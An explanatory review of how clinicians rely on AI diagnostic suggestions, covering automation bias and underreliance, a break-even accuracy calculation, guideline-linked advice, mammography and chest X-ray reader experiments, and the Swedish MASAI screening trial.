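# Human-AI collaboration in diagnosis: how clinicians use AI suggestions, and what linking them to medical protocols does

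## How an AI suggestion enters a diagnosis, and what linking it to a protocol means

In human-AI collaboration in diagnosis, a clinician and a piece of software both assess the same patient, and the clinician makes the final decision. The software may be an image-reading program that marks a suspicious spot on a scan, or a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 empirical studies from January 2015 to October 2025 on clinicians working with AI, 88 of which dealt with diagnostic interpretation.

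Medicine had ways of standardising diagnosis long before AI. Professional bodies publish guidelines, hospitals write protocols, and specialists agree on the findings required to diagnose a disease. Developers can link an AI suggestion to these standards or build it without them. A link gives clinicians something familiar to check the suggestion against, but it can also make a wrong suggestion look authoritative.

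### One patient, from first symptom to decision

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman with diabetes and a weak heart has had a cough for three weeks and now gets breathless on the stairs. Her doctor asks about her symptoms (the history), listens to her chest, and orders blood tests and an X-ray. She could have pneumonia, worsening heart failure, or perhaps lung cancer, so the doctor keeps a list of candidates, which clinicians call a differential diagnosis. Each result makes a candidate more or less likely until one becomes the working diagnosis.

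The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee, describes this as a loop. Clinicians gather information, interpret it, revise the working diagnosis and ask whether they know enough to stop. They can start treatment once the remaining doubt is small enough for a sensible decision, and the response to treatment is itself evidence. If the woman takes antibiotics for a week and her cough does not improve, pneumonia becomes less likely.

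AI can come in at several points along this path. An image-reading program may draw a box around a shadow on the X-ray. Once the results are in, the doctor may type them into a chatbot and get back a ranked list of diagnoses. Or the software may show nothing until the doctor has written up the notes and the plan, and then flag what looks like an omission. The box affects where the doctor looks and the list affects which diagnoses the doctor considers, while the flag appears after the doctor has already decided on one.

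In an AI-first arrangement, the clinician sees the AI's output before recording a view, and in a clinician-first arrangement, afterwards. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* lists timing among the open design questions and includes a third option, in which the doctor switches the display on and off. The researchers worry that showing the output immediately may bias the reading. They suggest that delaying it may also help prevent deskilling, the loss of a skill a clinician already had.

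An image-reading program can influence the doctor even when it marks nothing. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, use the term "AI omission trust" for cases where a clinician takes the absence of an alert as reassurance, whatever the program's miss rate. They imagine a program that finds 95% of lung nodules and returns "no findings" for a patient whose nodule is among the other 5%. The radiologist looks less carefully and misses the nodule too, and the record shows an ordinary human oversight with no trace of the AI. They present no data on how often this happens. They also argue that asking clinicians to commit to a judgement first gives no protection here, but that seems right only if the rule covers flagged films alone. If radiologists must record a reading of every film before seeing any output, they will have examined the film before a "no findings" result can reassure them.

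### Guidelines, protocols and criteria

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations, published by a professional or public body, on how to diagnose or treat a condition. A protocol is a fixed set of steps that an institution or health system expects clinicians to follow in a given situation, so it is narrower and more binding than a guideline. Diagnostic criteria are the listed findings that must be present before a clinician gives a diagnosis or a grade. For the woman with the cough, the guideline might be a national document on pneumonia. The protocol might be her hospital's rule on who gets an X-ray and how fast, and the criteria might be the short list of signs that separates pneumonia from bronchitis.

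Clinicians use these documents because no one can read all the research, and because a patient's care should not depend on who is on duty. *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* (Tseng, Brar and colleagues, 2025) describes a single recommendation as a brief statement that answers one clinical question, such as when and how to screen for or investigate a disease. People who write recommendations draw on research where it exists and on expert opinion where it doesn't, and they often grade the quality of the evidence.

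The same review shows the limits of guidelines. Tseng and colleagues examined all 2,509 recommendations in 18 Canadian guidelines on 14 common diseases. About 72% addressed only one disease, and 72% gave no information on the age, sex or ethnicity of the patients they applied to. Like most patients in general practice, the woman with the cough has other conditions, in her case diabetes and heart disease. *Epidemiological strategies for adapting clinical practice guidelines* reports that nine in ten of these patients have more than one chronic condition. It also describes a 2005 exercise in which Cynthia Boyd and colleagues combined the guideline recommendations for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with several diseases. The resulting regimen had 12 medications in 19 doses.

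This is partly because researchers often exclude patients with several diseases from the trials that guidelines are based on, as *The Effects of Comorbidity on the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* points out. Guideline writers therefore have little evidence about these patients. Guidelines also become dated, since the editions that Tseng and colleagues counted as current were from 2012 to 2018, and some were already six years old when the newest came out.

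### Four ways to link a suggestion to them

Early decision support software consisted almost entirely of rules that developers encoded from guidelines, so a clinician could trace the logic from finding to advice. Karraz and Shahin contrast this with current AI, whose recommendations come from statistical patterns that are often hard to interpret. A guideline-linked suggestion is AI advice tied to a guideline, protocol or set of diagnostic criteria, and the link restores some of that traceability. Designers can make this link in four main ways.

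An AI program can display its suggestion in the protocol's own categories. Suppose the woman's hospital sorts chest X-rays into three groups: no follow-up, a repeat film in six weeks, or a CT scan within two weeks. If the program displays "CT within two weeks" instead of "0.62", the doctor doesn't have to work out what to do about the number, and the staff all know what the phrase commits them to. But the doctor no longer sees that the score was just above the cut-off of 0.60.

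An AI system can explain its suggestion using diagnostic criteria. For example, it can show "pneumonia" together with the findings that support it: fever, fast breathing and a new shadow on the chest X-ray. The doctor can check each finding against the patient, and will notice if the list includes a fever the patient never had. This explanation is only as good as the match between the list and how the software reached its answer. Software can reach an answer from patterns in the image and add the criteria afterwards, in which case the list is no evidence that the answer is sound.

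A third design quotes or cites the guideline next to the answer, so that the doctor can read the passage and judge whether it applies. The danger is that a real passage may not support the answer, or may concern a different kind of patient. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Physicians in the study were more likely to accept correct advice when a citation seemed to support it, but also less likely to reject wrong advice.

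Finally, the software can check the clinician's plan against the guideline. For example, the doctor writes "pneumonia, antibiotics, home", and the software displays a reminder that the guideline recommends a follow-up X-ray for a patient of this age. AI Consult, the tool evaluated in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), works this way. This kind of check is clinician-first because the doctor writes a plan before seeing the software's feedback, which guards against merely copying an answer. But if the software takes the written diagnosis as given, it can only test whether the plan suits that diagnosis, so a correct plan for pneumonia will pass even when the patient actually has a heart problem.

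None of these designs corrects flaws in the guideline itself. A suggestion may follow the pneumonia guideline exactly and still be poor advice for a patient with three illnesses. A clinician whose training stresses following guidelines may find this error harder to reject than an obvious misreading of the X-ray.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad

Reliance is how far a clinician's final decision follows the AI's suggestion. Overreliance is following a wrong suggestion. It results from automation bias, the tendency to let the software's output replace independent analysis. Underreliance, which is rejecting or ignoring a correct suggestion, gets less attention but is common. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, for instance, dermatologists mostly kept their own view even when they were wrong and the AI was right.

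Asking clinicians whether they trust an AI is a poor way to measure how they use its suggestions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, explains that trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. A person can trust a system without checking it, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. The important thing to measure is appropriate reliance, which means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Only two of the 22 experiments used participants with relevant expertise, so most of this literature's evidence on reliance comes from novices. In the clinical literature, Strong and colleagues found 57 studies that measured trust, of which 41 used self-reports and only six compared trust with the AI's correctness.

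How often clinicians agree with the AI is not a much better measure, because the same rate of agreement can produce very different accuracy. Suppose a doctor reads three X-rays, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the AI is right on two and she follows it on two. She gets all three right if she overrides the AI's mistake, but only one if she overrides a correct answer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when AI accuracy and reliance are both 66.7%, joint accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%.

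### The break-even point

A more useful calculation separates the two situations. Let p be the AI's standalone accuracy, meaning how often it is right when no clinician is involved. Let c be the clinician's accuracy after right advice, and w the clinician's accuracy after wrong advice. Then

accuracy with AI = p·c + (1−p)·w

If b is the clinician's unaided accuracy, the AI helps when this sum exceeds b. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even point:

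p = (b−w)/(c−w)

As a hypothetical example, suppose doctors are right 75% of the time unaided, 90% after right advice and 40% after wrong advice. The break-even point, where the AI's advice neither helps nor hurts overall, is an AI accuracy of (75−40)/(90−40), or 70%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the doctors' accuracy rises to 80%, five percentage points better than alone. If it is right 60% of the time, their accuracy falls to 70%, five points worse than alone.

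In this example, an AI that is right 72% of the time is less accurate than the doctors, yet it raises their accuracy to 76% because they reject some of its errors. Once the AI's own accuracy passes 80%, doctors using it do worse than the AI alone. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they reach only 85%. So an AI can make doctors more accurate even when the two together are less accurate than the AI alone.

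The formula also shows that the value of a protocol link depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a link makes both correct and incorrect suggestions more persuasive, so that c rises from 90% to 94% and w falls from 40% to 25%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises from 85% to about 87%. If it is right 70% of the time, accuracy falls from 75% to about 73%. The same link can therefore help in one hospital and harm in another, even if clinicians in both respond to it in the same way. To help regardless of the AI's accuracy, a link has to raise c without lowering w, which means helping clinicians tell good suggestions from bad ones.

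In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) break c and w down into unaided accuracy and how often people switch to the AI's answer. They assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. Then c is the unaided accuracy plus the share of cases in which people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and w is the unaided accuracy minus the share in which they switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Across ten datasets, four of them medical and the rest on matters such as fake videos and hotel reviews, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its right answer only 34% of the time and kept their own right answer 80% of the time. They lost more by keeping wrong answers than by giving up right ones. For doctors who are right 75% of the time unaided, these rates would give a c of 83.5%, a w of 60% and a break-even point of about 64%.

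### When the AI fails on the hard cases

This arithmetic treats b as one number, which assumes that clinicians do equally well on the cases the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong, but they usually don't. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, gave 69 physicians chest X-rays on which the AI was deliberately wrong a third of the time. Without the AI, the physicians were right on 45% of the films that the AI got right and 24% of those it got wrong. When they saw the AI's bare diagnosis, the figures were 64% and 27%. The wrong advice did not detectably lower their accuracy, though the margins of error are wide with so few films. The 37-point gap between the two aided figures overstates the effect of wrong advice because the physicians did worse on those films even without the AI.

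The break-even formula gives the wrong answer on these numbers. Using the physicians' unaided accuracy over all the films, about 38%, it returns a threshold of 30%. But there is no threshold, because on the point estimates physicians did at least as well with the AI as without it in both groups of films. A safer calculation treats the two groups separately. It takes the gain over unaided accuracy on cases where the AI is right, subtracts the loss on cases where it is wrong, and weights each by how common those cases are.

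The error can also go in the opposite direction. An experimenter who plants wrong advice on ordinary cases may find that doctors still get 40% of them right. If the AI's real errors fall on harder cases, and doctors get only 25% of those right, the break-even point in the invented example rises from 70% to 77%.

Overlap between human and machine errors also limits how much a second opinion can help. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, point out that accuracy alone doesn't reveal this overlap. Of two models that are each right 90% of the time, one may miss the same cases as clinicians while the other catches cases they miss. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician errs on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.7% of cases, but in the example both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice that share.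 Real overlap can be greater. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), all five AI systems missed the leading diagnosis in eight of 150 cases, and every physician response missed it in seven of those eight.

### What a study can measure

In a vignette study, clinicians judge written or recorded cases instead of treating patients. The researchers know the right answer and decide when the AI will be wrong, so they can measure c and w directly. But these studies cannot show what clinicians do when they are tired and have a frightened patient in the room. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same real scans with and without AI, often weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. Strong and colleagues found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 42 of them had several readers or tested the same readers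 under both conditions. Only 36 of the 67 also reported how the AI did alone, so p is unknown in the rest.

A randomised trial in live care randomly assigns which patients, clinicians or clinics get the AI. It captures what the other designs leave out, including suggestions that nobody reads and patients who never return for a scan. But researchers often cannot establish the true diagnosis for every patient, so they can measure the net effect but not how much of it came from clinicians following good advice and how much from them following bad advice.

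The designs also tend to measure different things. Accuracy is whether the final diagnosis matches a reference standard, such as a biopsy or an expert panel. Adherence is whether the clinician did what the guideline or protocol calls for. Outcome is what happened to the patient. Good performance on one measure can accompany poor performance on another. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* scores an AI system named Doctorina on both diagnosis and management. In 23 cases its leading diagnosis was right but its tests or treatment scored below "good", and in 14 cases its diagnosis was wrong but both its tests and treatment scored good or better.

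Distinguishing accuracy from adherence is especially important for guideline-linked suggestions, because a tool built to move clinicians towards a guideline will tend to score well on adherence. The woman with the cough could get the recommended antibiotic within the recommended time, have a follow-up X-ray booked, and meet every item on the pneumonia checklist while her heart failure goes untreated.

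Better accuracy does not guarantee a better outcome. Strong and colleagues counted 121 of their 140 studies as reporting a positive result, but they warn against treating this as a measure of clinical benefit, since most of the studies did not follow patients beyond the decision. If the AI finds a tumour on a patient's X-ray but she then waits four months for a CT scan, such a study would count the detection as a success without measuring the effect of the delay.

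## Mammograms and chest X-rays: what readers do with right and wrong suggestions

Radiology suits experiments on how readers rely on AI because many readers can judge the same scan. Researchers have also run large studies of AI in live breast screening, so the mammogram experiments can be compared with what happened to actual patients.

### BI-RADS and the mammogram experiment

Radiologists report mammograms on a standard scale called the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 is a normal mammogram and category 2 a benign finding, and in both cases the woman returns for her next routine screening. Category 3 means probably benign and leads to another scan after a short interval, usually six months. Categories 4 and 5, suspicious and highly suspicious, lead to a biopsy. Doctors rely on the category to decide what to do next, although it is not a diagnosis, as the Radiological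 Society of North America (RSNA) explains in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). An error of one category can therefore matter a lot or hardly at all. Moving a finding from 3 to 4 sends a woman for a biopsy she would not otherwise have had, while moving it from 4 to 5 leaves the next step unchanged.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of a simulated AI system that they presented as real. The researchers chose the system's suggestions themselves. It looked like a real product, with a screen for loading the mammogram, an evaluation step and a heat map that the reader could turn off. The suggested category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

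| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, gave the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high. They scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias for those cases, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a clinic, these errors lead to extra scans and biopsies for healthy women.

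The table doesn't show how many of the errors the wrong suggestions caused. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there is no record of how these radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without one. A reader could also reject the suggested category and still pick another wrong one, so a wrong rating wasn't necessarily copied from the suggestion.

The advice in this experiment was linked to guidelines in the most direct way, because it used the same BI-RADS categories that the radiologists had to use for their own answers. That could plausibly make it more persuasive, since "BI-RADS 4" is a complete answer that implies a biopsy. Testing this would have required a second group of radiologists who received the same 12 errors in another form. Dratsch and colleagues had no such group, so their experiment shows only that accuracy was very poor when radiologists received wrong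 advice in BI-RADS categories.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

Two years earlier, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors treat advice from an AI differently from advice from a colleague. The researchers recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Six of each participant's eight suggestions were accurate, and two were not.

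The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label made no detectable difference to their diagnoses. Both groups did much worse after inaccurate advice, regardless of its labelled source. The radiologists' stated trust was therefore a poor guide to how much they relied on the advice. The result also suggests that part of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to follow advice, though this experiment also had no condition in which participants made diagnoses without advice.

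Wrong advice did the most harm when the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss things and accuracy depended heavily on the advice. Physicians also felt less confident when their diagnosis was wrong. They apparently suspected a problem somewhat, but not enough to reject the suggestion.

Gaube and colleagues also reported large differences between individuals. About 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both of the cases with inaccurate advice, and another 28% diagnosed both correctly. The researchers called the first group "susceptible" and the second "critical". With only two such cases per person, however, chance would produce nearly the same split. If every radiologist had an even chance on each case, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right, which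 is also close to what chance would give at their lower average accuracy. So this is weak evidence that some doctors are consistently more easily misled than others.

A later study by Feiyang Yu, Alex Moehring and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Stanford had far more data on individuals. It covered 140 radiologists, who looked for 15 kinds of abnormality in 324 chest X-ray cases, with and without AI. According to Healthcare in Europe's *How AI both helps and hurts radiologist performance* (2024), some of them improved with AI and others got worse. Experience, a specialism in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, although the researchers had expected experience to. Radiologists who did poorly alone did not consistently benefit either, which undercuts the common hope that AI will mainly help the weakest readers. More accurate AI predictions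 improved radiologists' performance, while inaccurate ones harmed it.

This does not necessarily contradict the mammogram experiment, where experience clearly helped. Dratsch and colleagues measured resistance to wrong advice, whereas the Harvard-MIT team measured the total effect of having AI. An experienced radiologist who trusts her own reading will reject more of the AI's errors but may also reject more of its correct answers, so the benefit and harm can cancel out. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

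### What later experiments changed

The experiments of 2021 and 2023 used fictitious AI systems and had no unaided readings for comparison. More recent experiments have addressed some of these limitations, and their results on the effects of wrong suggestions vary more.

In July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues published an eye-tracking study of how readers respond to errors made by a commercial AI tool. Ten mammography readers interpreted 60 cases alone, then again with the AI six weeks later. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them. It missed the cancer in 14 and marked something suspicious on 14 normal mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone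 to 39% with the AI. Older experiments could not measure this drop because they did not compare the same readers on the same cases with and without the software.

It also gives some support to the idea of "AI omission trust", which Karraz and Shahin proposed without data. When the software failed to mark these cancers, readers looked a little less intently, with slightly fewer (0.44 per second against 0.47) and shorter eye fixations. These small differences don't obviously account for such a large fall in detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

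False alarms had the opposite effect. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers were right 21% of the time without the AI and 39% of the time with it. On one of these, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it. The AI had put three marks on that image, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Readers may have done better because they found such low scores reassuring. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the suggestions gave a definite BI-RADS category, and inexperienced readers tended to follow those that were too high. Perhaps a mark with a score is easier to dismiss than a category, but the readers, software and mammograms all differed between the two studies, so this would need a direct test.

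Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan stayed closer to the BI-RADS design. They had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of the AI's BI-RADS-like recommendations by one category, which made the errors believable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the radiologists saw the AI first, they followed the altered advice in 36% of cases. The rate was 42% among the least experienced and 30% among the most experienced. These percentages count decisions that followed the error, so they measure overreliance more directly than the share of wrong ratings in the 2023 experiment.

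The Milan team also had radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's advice. They still changed a correct reading to match wrong advice in 34% of cases, so going first made little difference, although it did leave a record of their original reading. This result needs repeating because the study had only six readers, as does the finding that adding heat maps roughly halved both rates.

Clinician-first studies can also detect changes in confidence when the final category stays the same. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) read mammograms alone and then with AI. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. They changed the category for various reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something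 they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, they usually became more confident, and the main reason for the change was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. Becoming more confident without looking at the image again does not help the patient, and could discourage a doctor from asking a colleague.

### The case that underreliance costs more

Even in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists who were shown the correct category gave a different one about a fifth of the time. These cases of underreliance attracted less attention than the overreliance because the radiologists' ratings were so poor when they were shown the 12 planted errors.

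Whether readers make more errors by following wrong suggestions or by ignoring right ones depends largely on how often the AI is wrong. With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones on the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists' percentages work out to about six errors despite right advice and about ten after wrong advice. If the AI had been wrong on only two of the 40 and the radiologists had responded in the same way, they would have made about eight errors despite right advice and fewer than two after wrong advice.

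In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) found that rejecting correct AI advice hurt diagnostic performance more than accepting incorrect advice did. They had 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees from ten countries, with an average age of 28.5, look for bleeding in head CT scans. Each participant reviewed the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with its prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain. Annotations reduced this problem, mostly on difficult cases with a bleed.

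The work appeared as a preprint in November 2024, and its abstract reports which loss was larger but not by how much. As the arithmetic above shows, the result should hold only for an AI about as accurate as the one tested. Still, its direction fits evidence from other fields. Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with an AI switched to its right answer only about a third of the time. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's esophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases, and the experienced ones were especially reluctant to take it.

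Doctors reject correct advice most when they are unsure. This may be because a hard scan gives them little to check the suggestion against. If a doctor can't see the bleed, a suggestion that there is one looks mistaken, and keeping her own view feels like the careful choice. That would also explain why showing the location helped.

### Residents who had and had not done a breast rotation

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten radiology residents in their first three years of training with ten in their fourth or fifth year who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident read 15 invented cases, presented as written reports without images, and gave a BI-RADS category and a plan, such as a biopsy or annual screening. Every case included the AI's estimate of the risk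 of cancer as a percentage and an interpretation of it. Each case had one version with a sensible estimate and another with a misleading one, and residents were shown one of the two at random.

The junior residents chose the right plan in 77% of cases with sensible estimates and 45% with misleading ones. When the patient had cancer, the figure fell from 92% to 48%. The misleading estimates barely affected the senior residents, who scored 91% and 89%.

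The residents resisted wrong suggestions much better than even the very experienced radiologists did in 2023, probably more because the errors were easier to spot than because of the residents' skill. The misleading estimates differed from the sensible ones by between 33 and 80 percentage points. Anyone who knows the scale can see that an estimate of 10% contradicts a written report describing an obviously cancerous lump. The senior residents noticed this and gave the misleading estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while the junior residents gave them 3. A shift of one category on a real image, as in Milan, is much harder to notice.

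The researchers also suggest that misleading advice affected the plan more than the BI-RADS category, but their figures conflict. If the claim is true, it matters for protocol links, because doctors could classify a finding correctly and still not take the step that the category calls for. The researchers report that in 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right category despite a misleading estimate, the residents followed the AI to the wrong plan. They report the reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, in only 4.3% of evaluations. But by their own totals, residents given misleading estimates chose the right plan 101 times and the right category only 93 times, so a right plan with a wrong category must have been the more common mismatch. Accuracy did fall more for the plan than for the category (17 percentage points against 11), but the margins of error overlap widely.

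### Would doctors learn from seeing the results?

Doctors might adjust to an AI's mistakes if they see them, but none of the experiments above told participants how their patients fared. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians this feedback in two experiments, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, though they studied treatment rather than diagnosis.

The physicians imagined treating patients who had a made-up disease with a drug of unknown effectiveness. An AI had supposedly classified each patient as highly or barely sensitive to the drug. For each of 60 patients, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, so in the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

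The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and to 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the right answer for both was 50. Most still believed the label after seeing the evidence against it 60 times.

Part of the explanation is that following the AI's label made the label look correct. The drug worked, and the patients labelled "highly sensitive" got it more often, so about 65% of them would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A physician roughly counting recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she had to look only at the patients who had received the drug, who recovered equally often under both labels.

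The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, removed this justification. This time, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the drug had no effect and recoveries were equally common under both labels. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero.

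Vinas and colleagues also offer a more charitable reading. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications and protocols unless they have a strong reason to challenge them. These doctors knew nothing about the disease and couldn't tell whether anyone had validated the AI, so deferring to it may have been sensible at the start. But that doesn't explain why, after 60 patients, they still thought a useless drug worked. No group saw the same labels from a human source, so the results can't show that the effect came from attributing the labels to AI. As in the chest X-ray experiment, the doctors' opinions of AI did not predict their behavior. In the first experiment, those who thought the AI more reliable were no more likely to follow its classification.

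Radiologists have a harder task than these physicians did, because their feedback is slower and less complete. If an AI rates a mammogram as normal and the radiologist accepts this, the woman doesn't have a biopsy that could reveal a missed cancer. The mistake is discovered only if she develops symptoms months later or the next screening detects the cancer. Researchers therefore have to follow many women for years to find out whether AI has led radiologists to miss cancers.

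### Live screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial to introduce AI into a mammography screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden either to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to reading with AI.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software gave each examination a risk score. Two radiologists read the examinations with a high score, and only one read those with a low or intermediate score. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to look at, and they were free to disagree with the marks. The sorting is a different kind of link to a protocol from a BI-RADS suggestion, because the score determined how many radiologists would read an examination before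 any of them saw it, so nobody had the chance to accept or reject the score.

Sorting accounts for most of the saving in work. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. That makes roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a reduction of 45%, and the trial measured 44%. Sorting also creates a danger when the software overlooks a cancer. The examination is then likely to get a low score, so only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist sees no mark. The eye-tracking study found that readers do badly in such cases.

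The best check on this is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. They are often aggressive, and a reader could have caught some of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (82 against 93 in total). The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

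Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers. The trial does not establish a reduction, because the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show only that reading with AI would not lead to over 20% more interval cancers than reading without it. The upper limit of 18% narrowly met that goal.

Radiologists with AI also found more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly got the all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups, so finding more cancers did not raise the rate of false alarms. Sensitivity, the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of this improvement comes from the higher count at screening, where AI added 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while it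 reduced interval cancers by only 0.2. Many of the other additional cancers would presumably have been caught at the next round, so those women benefited from an earlier diagnosis. Some may never have caused trouble, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

The expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reasonable but not decisive, since a small invasive cancer can grow too slowly to cause harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial's analyses did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

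Other screening programmes have reported gains with other arrangements. In Germany, a non-randomised study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's result, which rules out automation bias in the first reading. Examinations with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had picked them out. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) calculates an average over MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and the Korean study but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions.

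### How both results can be true

Wrong suggestions roughly halved readers' sensitivity in the eye-tracking study, yet radiologists with AI did better in live screening. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer, and the software marks the cancer in 85 and misses it in 15. Without the software, radiologists find 64 of those 85 cancers and 11 of the other 15, or 75 in total. With it, they find 76 of the 85 but only 6 of the 15, a fall similar to the one in the eye-tracking study. Their total rises to 82.

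A researcher who studied only the 15 unmarked cancers would correctly report that AI had cut detection nearly in half, while one who counted all 100 would correctly report a clear improvement. The overall result depends on the proportion of cancers the AI marks, and experimenters deliberately change that mix. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their test suggestions wrong, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. They needed a high rate because, at a realistic one, each radiologist would have seen too few wrong suggestions to measure a response. Their figures therefore measure how readers respond to wrong suggestions, but not how often those suggestions will occur in a clinic.

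Other differences probably have a similar effect. The radiologists in the experiments knew that no patient would suffer from their mistakes, which may have made them less careful. The experiments also counted BI-RADS errors that would have changed nothing for the patient, whereas MASAI counted cancers.

Radiologists in live screening may still follow wrong advice even when the overall result is good. In the invented example, at least five women get an all-clear although a radiologist working alone would have found their cancer. A trial would not reveal these cases, because it compares totals and more than five other women benefit. To find such women, a screening programme would have to take the interval cancers that the software had scored as low risk and ask radiologists who had not seen the scores to reread the original mammograms.

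## Explanations shown beside a diagnosis: heat maps and written reasoning

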